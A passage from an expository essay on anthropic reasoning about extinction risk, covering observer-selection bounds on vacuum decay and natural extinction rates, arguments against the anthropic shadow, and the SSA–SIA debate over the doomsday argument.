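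Tegmark and Bostrom multiply this survival factor by an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each date. The time observers take to evolve is unknown, but it cancels out of the calculation. If τ were 2.5 billion years, only 5% of observers would live on planets that formed as late as Earth or later, so Tegmark and Bostrom rule out smaller values of τ at 95% confidence. The lower limit on τ is 1.6 billion years at 99% confidence and 1.1 billion at 99.9%, so they put the risk at no more than about one in a billion a year.

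An earlier version of the argument appeared in Nature. Kent (2005) soon objected, in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, that frequent planet-destroying catastrophes would not imply that most civilisations arose much earlier than ours. If disasters strike planets one at a time, the danger to a planet begins only when it forms, so an early planet and a late one have the same chance of lasting 4.6 billion years. The formation date does matter for vacuum decay, because it also destroys the places where later planets would have formed. Kent withdrew the paper two days later. In their extended version, dated the same day, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and use the formation date only for vacuum decay.

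Tegmark and Bostrom also apply their limit to particle accelerators. A safety report for the collider at Brookhaven in New York suggested that nature would trigger any such disaster at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would. Dividing their annual limit of one in a billion by 1,000 gives an annual accelerator risk below one in a trillion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that the collider had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the flaw in its safety case. The repair relies on anthropic reasoning and a complex model of planet formation, and Ord and colleagues warn that a mistake in either could matter more than a risk of one in a trillion. The limit also does not cover nuclear war, engineered diseases, or a natural disaster that killed every human but left the planet habitable.

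### What 200,000 years of survival imply

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimate the natural risk to humans from all causes together. They assume a constant extinction rate μ, so the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is about one in a million, while at a very low rate it is close to one. Survival for that long is therefore about a million times as likely at the low rate, and they treat 1 in 14,000 as an almost certain upper bound. Requiring a ratio of only ten to one lowers the bound to 1 in 87,000. As with the urn, a strong enough initial belief in a high rate could outweigh this evidence.

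They then ask whether a selection effect could have made this record misleading, because if people need a long time to develop writing and science, anyone able to date fossils will find a long past. To account for this, they calculate the probability of a history of at least 200,000 years among only those human species that survive long enough to become observers.

In their first model, becoming observers is a single chance event that is equally likely to happen in any year. Even if this event is extraordinarily improbable, the bounds change by less than a factor of two. Suppose a species typically dies out after 1,000 years, while becoming observers would take a million years on average. The few species that do become observers will typically have done so within about 1,000 years, so their past will be short. A past of 200,000 years is therefore still strong evidence against such a high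 extinction rate.

The result is different if a species always takes a fixed time to produce observers. If that time is 195,000 years, any observers will find at least that much history behind them, however dangerous their world is. For a species that has survived 200,000 years, only the last 5,000 therefore count as evidence about the danger.

| Assumption | Highest annual risk, ten-to-one standard | Highest annual risk, million-to-one standard |
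|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years, no correction | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 200,000 years, observers arise by one very improbable event | 1 in 53,000 | 1 in 12,000 |
| 200,000 years, observers always take 195,000 years | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 360 |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*), no correction | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Two models lie between these extremes. In one, observers become more likely to arise as time passes, and in the other, they arise only after several steps. Both can produce a large bias, but only if it is almost impossible for observers to arise early. To make a 200,000-year past typical at an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 per year, the second model needs 16 steps, which puts the chance of observers arising within the first 10,000 years below one in a trillion.

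Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such confidence unreasonable. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, humanity would have had less than a one in 100 million chance of surviving 200,000 years, and they see no reason why an equally unlikely event could not have produced scientists early instead. They add that people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, long before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This is some evidence that development could have gone faster, though people who made art may still have been very far from being able to date fossils.

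Other species provide a check that depends less on our own survival. The highest cited estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for each species. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. Supervolcanoes are the hardest case for the bound, since by one estimate an eruption of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happens every 17,000 years. If each of these killed everyone, the risk would be close to the strict bound and well above the looser one, but evidence from Toba suggests that most would not.

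The bound applies only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history. For comparison, the paper uses President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis was between one in three and even. If a nuclear war had a one in a thousand chance of causing extinction, the risk of extinction in 1962 was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the paper's highest figure for the annual risk from all natural causes.

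## The case that neither argument should change the estimate

Thomas argues that people who estimate the rate of disasters from their past don't need to correct for their own survival. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues allowed for the possibility that they do, and Tegmark and Bostrom designed their method to make that correction. People who have survived a dangerous period will usually find fewer disasters in their past than the true rate would suggest, but their survival is also evidence that the rate is low. On Thomas's account these two effects cancel, so a long record is as good a guide to the rate of disasters as it would be if the disasters were harmless.

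### The two questions behind 5.5

The 2010 paper's figure of 5.5 comes from an example in which an eruption has a 1/2 chance of happening in each period and humanity has a one-in-ten chance of surviving it. Someone who knew the chance was 1/2 would expect survivors to find eruptions in about 1/11 of their past periods, which is the chance divided by 5.5. Geologists instead know the frequency and want to infer the chance. If they found eruptions in 1/11 of a great many periods, Thomas would have them conclude that the chance is about 1/11. Multiplying that frequency by 5.5 would be a mistake, because the factor was derived for predicting the frequency from a known chance.

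To see how the cancellation works, suppose that geologists have examined eleven periods and found one eruption, and that the chance of an eruption in each period is either 1/11 or 1/2.

| Evidence | Probability if the chance is 1/11 | Probability if the chance is 1/2 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survived all eleven periods | 39% | 0.14% | 281 to 1 for 1/11 |
| There was exactly one eruption, given that humanity survived | 9.9% | 39% | 3.9 to 1 for 1/2 |
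| Both together | 3.9% | 0.054% | 72 to 1 for 1/11 |

The second row is the anthropic shadow. Taken alone, it makes the higher chance look more probable, but the first row outweighs it. The final ratio of 72 to 1 is also what you would get from a coin that landed heads once in eleven tosses. The general formula shows why. With n periods, k eruptions, a chance P of an eruption and a chance Q of surviving each one,

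P(k eruptions and survival) = C(n, k) × P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k) × Q^k

The danger to humanity enters only through Q^k, which is the same for every value of P. So once you know how many eruptions there were, the fact that people survived them is no further evidence of how often eruptions happen.

The second model in the 2010 paper has the same structure. A disaster happens with probability α on each of N occasions, and each disaster is lethal with probability β. After averaging over β, the most probable value of α is the observed frequency, k/N. To get a shadow from this model, you would have to divide by (1 − αβ)^N, the probability that anyone survives to observe, which amounts to deleting the first row of the table.

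### Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars

Eddington's fishing net made the anthropic shadow seem plausible, since a net with six-inch holes could not have caught a small fish. Thomas changes the story so that you know someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond. The large holes are now good evidence that the pond has no small fish, although your catch still could not have included one. The inference therefore depends on whether the facts that limited your evidence are themselves evidence about the pond. Unlike the size of the holes in an ordinary net, which is not evidence about the fish, the existence of people after a long run of dangerous periods is evidence about the danger.

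In Thomas's main example, Jack belongs to a late generation on Earth, and Jill lives at the same time on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. If an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, Jill would have been alive to discover it from Earth's record, so she can treat Earth's survival as evidence about the eruption rate. Jack could not have made that discovery. But they know the same history, including the fact that Jack and Jill both exist, and differ only in that each also knows which of the two they are. Given their shared knowledge, being Jack and being Jill are equally probable whatever the eruption rate, so learning which one they are should not change either person's estimate.

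The argument also covers eruptions that nobody could survive. Thomas compares Jack to someone who has seen a coin land tails 1,000 times in a row. That person should think the chance of heads is close to zero, but probably slightly above it. Jack should think the same about the chance of a fatal eruption.

By this reasoning, both of the bounds corrected for the shadow overstated the danger. In Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' worst case, only the last 5,000 years of human history count as evidence. Thomas replies that surviving the first 195,000 years was evidence too. Including it gives the uncorrected likelihood times a constant, so the highest annual risk on the ten-to-one standard returns from 1 in 2,200 to 1 in 87,000. Tegmark and Bostrom took the existence of observers for granted and asked only why Earth had formed so late. Thomas instead counts all 13.7 billion years without vacuum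 decay as evidence, which raises the lower limit on the average time before a region is destroyed from 2.5 to 4.5 billion years at 95% confidence.

### When a shadow can return

*Against Anthropic Shadow* (Crisford, 2022) uses two guns to test the defence that survival is not evidence because nobody could have observed the alternative. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pick one at random, point it at yourself, pull the trigger and live. If surviving gave you no evidence about which gun you hold, you should not mind swapping guns before a second round. But you have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds if you keep the same gun, and about 0.1% if you swap. A commenter who had defended the shadow on the grounds that survival is not evidence later withdrew the argument.

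The disagreement between SSA and SIA does not support the anthropic shadow argument either. Suppose the risk of extinction at the end of the first year is either 1/2 or 1/10, with equal probability. The world lasts at most two years, and one observer lives in each. You find yourself in year two.

Under SSA, the probability of being the second observer is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 if the risk is high, and 9/10 × 1/2 = 9/20 if it is low. The odds are 5 to 9, so your credence in the higher risk is 5/14, or about 36%. SIA first weights the two hypotheses by their expected numbers of observers, 1.5 and 1.9, so your credence in the higher risk is 15/34 before you know the year. The probability that a random observer is in year two is 1/3 if the risk is high and 9/19 if it is low, which brings your credence to 5/14 again. Both rules give the same result because every world that reaches year two contains two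 observers. A full anthropic shadow would have left your credence at 1/2.

Crisford works out an exception. It requires a very large number of inhabited planets that all share the same unknown risk, and a reference class that contains only observers at our own stage of history. Some planets will then reach year two whether the risk is high or low. Every member of the class lives in year two, so being there is no evidence about the risk.

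| Assumptions | Credence in the higher risk after reaching year two |
|---|---|
| One planet, SSA or SIA | 36% |
| Very many planets with one shared risk, SIA | 36% |
| Very many planets with one shared risk, SSA with all observers in the class | 41% |
| Very many planets with one shared risk, SSA with only year-two observers in the class | 50% |

Both conditions are hard to meet. If each planet has its own risk, 5/14 of all year-two observers live on the dangerous ones, so even the narrow class gives 36%. Supervolcano risk depends on a planet's geology, so the exception fits it poorly. The rate of vacuum decay, if fixed by the laws of physics, might be the same everywhere, but that example would need many universes instead of many planets. Crisford also asks what "the same stage" would mean outside a toy model. It could mean 4.5 billion years into a planet's history, 3.7 billion years into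 the history of life or 100,000 years after the first language. And if the class moved forward with its members, they could never learn from surviving, however many dangers they had passed.

The 41% in the third row comes from a different effect, the doomsday argument. A low risk means more observers in total, so you are less likely to be any particular one of them. This effect also appears on a single planet if the world might last a third year. If the same risk applies again at the end of year two, an observer in that year should assign the higher risk a probability of about 40% under SSA and still 36% under SIA. Rejecting the anthropic shadow therefore does not refute the doomsday argument.

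### Counting one's existence as evidence

SIA removes the doomsday shift exactly. In the earlier example, birth rank raised the probability of a total of 200 billion people, rather than 200 trillion, from 5% to 98%. SIA first divides the odds of the smaller total by 1,000, because it would contain a thousandth as many people. Birth rank then multiplies them by 1,000:

odds after = (5 / 95) × (1 / 1,000) × 1,000 = 5 / 95

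The probability is back at 5%. In *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*, Ćirković accepts this arithmetic but calls SIA an ad hoc hypothesis with no compelling argument for it.

In one of Olum's arguments, an experimenter tosses a fair coin and fills ten numbered rooms with people from a large pool if it lands heads, or a thousand rooms if it lands tails. If she picks people at random, being picked is evidence for tails, and finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms brings the odds back to even. If she had guaranteed you a place, being picked would not be evidence either way, and finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms would make heads 99% probable. SSA alone treats your existence like the guaranteed place. But the experimenter could have guaranteed places to at most ten people, because heads fills only ten rooms. If the coin landed tails, the other 990 people could not reason as you do,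 although nothing about them seems different.

Olum also describes a gambler who is about to throw fair dice and will spend any winnings on space colonies. Winning would greatly increase the number of future people and make her an unusually early human. By SSA alone, she should therefore think a win less likely than the odds of fair dice imply. Ćirković answers such cases by separating physical probabilities from those that express our ignorance, and adds that the cases involve no logical contradiction. This distinction helps less with fair dice, whose physical probabilities the gambler already knows, than with an asteroid whose orbit nobody has measured.

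SIA also has a strange consequence. In an example from Bostrom, physicists have narrowed the possible theories of the universe down to two, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A cheap experiment would show which is right, but a presumptuous philosopher tells them it is unnecessary because SIA already makes the theory with more observers a trillion times more probable.

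Olum largely sides with the presumptuous philosopher, consistent with his view that possible observers count in the same way as actual ones. But he also suggests that theories that propose larger universes might deserve lower initial credence. Otherwise a crank could claim that every planet has unimaginably many hidden copies, and the number alone would outweigh every scientist's doubts. This discount would block the philosopher's conclusion, but it has to apply only to cosmological theories. If it also applied to the length of human history, it would cancel the weight that SIA gives to a larger human population, and the probability in the example would go back up to 98%.

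### Knowing the chances and knowing who you are

Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, reaches the same result without treating existence as evidence. He starts from the philosopher David Lewis's principle that you should normally set your credence equal to the known objective chance. Suppose there is a 50% chance that humanity ends after 100 billion people and a 50% chance that it ends after 100 quadrillion, and you learn that you are the 70 billionth person. Under SSA alone, you would match your credence to these chances before learning your birth rank, and then multiply the odds of early extinction by a million. Thomas thinks you should match it to them after learning your rank, so your credence in early extinction is 50%.

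Thomas's reason is that people who toss coins normally know who they are and when they are living, and Lewis's principle has to work for them. If your credences should match the chances once you know your rank, then before learning it you should have been almost certain of the larger total. He accepts this, because knowing nothing about your own place in the world would be so bizarre that we have no firm intuitions about it.

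The principle also applies to the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday, and if the coin landed tails, they erase her memory and wake her again on Tuesday. If she learns that it is Monday, she knows her place in either possible world, and her credence in heads should be one half. Before learning this, she should therefore think "heads and Monday" as probable as "tails and Monday". By the same reasoning, "heads and Monday" is as probable as "tails and Tuesday". These are the only three possibilities, so on waking she should give heads a credence of one third. Many philosophers accept that answer, but anyone who is sure the answer is one half has a reason to reject Thomas's principle.

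The principle also applies only where there is an objective chance for a credence to match. The 5% in the earlier example summarised evidence about weapons, diseases and asteroids, and nobody knows the objective chance of extinction. For Schwarz's device, there may be no objective chance, because the uncertainty is only about a digit. Extending the result to such cases requires a further argument about initial credences.

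Tomasik's *Anthropics without Reference Classes* discusses another approach, from the statistician Radford Neal, which uses everything a person remembers and needs no reference class. You ask how probable it is, under each hypothesis, that someone with exactly your memories exists. Only a person living about now could have them, and the number of people living now is the same whether humanity dies out soon or lasts for a million years. The probability is therefore the same under both hypotheses, and your credence stays at 5%. Brewer and colleagues also start from a person's memories, but their factor of 1/N comes from a selection step that Neal's method lacks.

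As Tomasik notes, this method works well in small, finite cases but has problems in a sufficiently large multiverse. There, at least one person with your memories would almost certainly exist on any theory, so that fact could not help you choose between theories. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026), in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, instead weight each universe that a theory allows by the number of observers in it who share your exact beliefs at this moment. This avoids having to decide whether Neanderthals belong in the reference class, and people in the distant future would not normally count, because they would believe different things. The doomsday shift disappears again, though the weighting still favours larger universes, as SIA does.

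### Whether SIA really cancels the shift

Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, argues that the doomsday argument survives SIA. SIA favours universes with more observers, but it does not distinguish between a few enormous civilisations and many small ones with the same total population. Simpson pictures civilisations as urns of numbered balls, mixes all the balls together and draws one. If the total number of balls is fixed, a low number favours many small urns, because each urn has only one ball with that number. Assuming a standard family of distributions for civilisation sizes, Simpson recovers Gott's rule. He estimates a 0.2% annual extinction risk and a 13% chance that humanity does not survive this century.

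The result depends on whether the total number of observers or the number of civilisations is held fixed. Suppose the universe contains 200 trillion observers. They could form a thousand civilisations of 200 billion or a single one of 200 trillion. A thousand people would have your birth rank in the first case and one in the second, so the odds shift towards smaller civilisations by a factor of 1,000. Suppose instead that there are a thousand inhabited planets in either case. A thousand people would then have your rank whether civilisations are large or small, and SIA would not change the initial odds. Simpson's calculation therefore works only if the number of civilisations is inversely proportional to their size. The second assumption seems more natural, because the number of planets where intelligent life begins has no obvious reason to depend on how long that life later lasts.

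Simpson has a better point about starting credences. If your credence in a civilisation of N people is proportional to 1/N, up to a limit of 10^100 people, SIA makes you 99% certain that you belong to a civilisation of more than 10^98 before you know your birth rank. Thomas would reply that nobody is ever ignorant of their birth rank in this way. Simpson also objects to arguments from exact memories. If you hear that a particular set of lottery numbers came up at some time, you should not conclude that there have been a great many draws, because nobody chose those numbers in advance. This counts against using the improbability of your memories as evidence for a crowded universe. It is a weaker objection to Neal's answer to the doomsday argument, which needs only that your memories are equally improbable whether humanity's future is short or long.

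Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, bases the doomsday argument on importance instead of birth rank. If 10 billion people live at the time that decides whether humanity survives, they make up 10% of a total of 100 billion but only 0.01% of 100 trillion. Being one of them therefore raises a 5% credence in the smaller total to 98%. Mogensen argues that this version escapes the main flaw in the original, though one can avoid its conclusion by becoming much less confident that anyone alive today can affect the long-run future.

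The dispute over the anthropic shadow is about whether to weigh survival as evidence or assume it from the start, and the example of the two guns is a strong reason to weigh it. The dispute over the doomsday argument is about whether people's credences should match the known chances before or after they learn who they are. If the credences match before, people who then learn who they are must treat fair dice as biased against a gambler who would found colonies if he won. If they match only afterwards, anyone who does not yet know their place in human history must be almost certain that humanity has a vast future.
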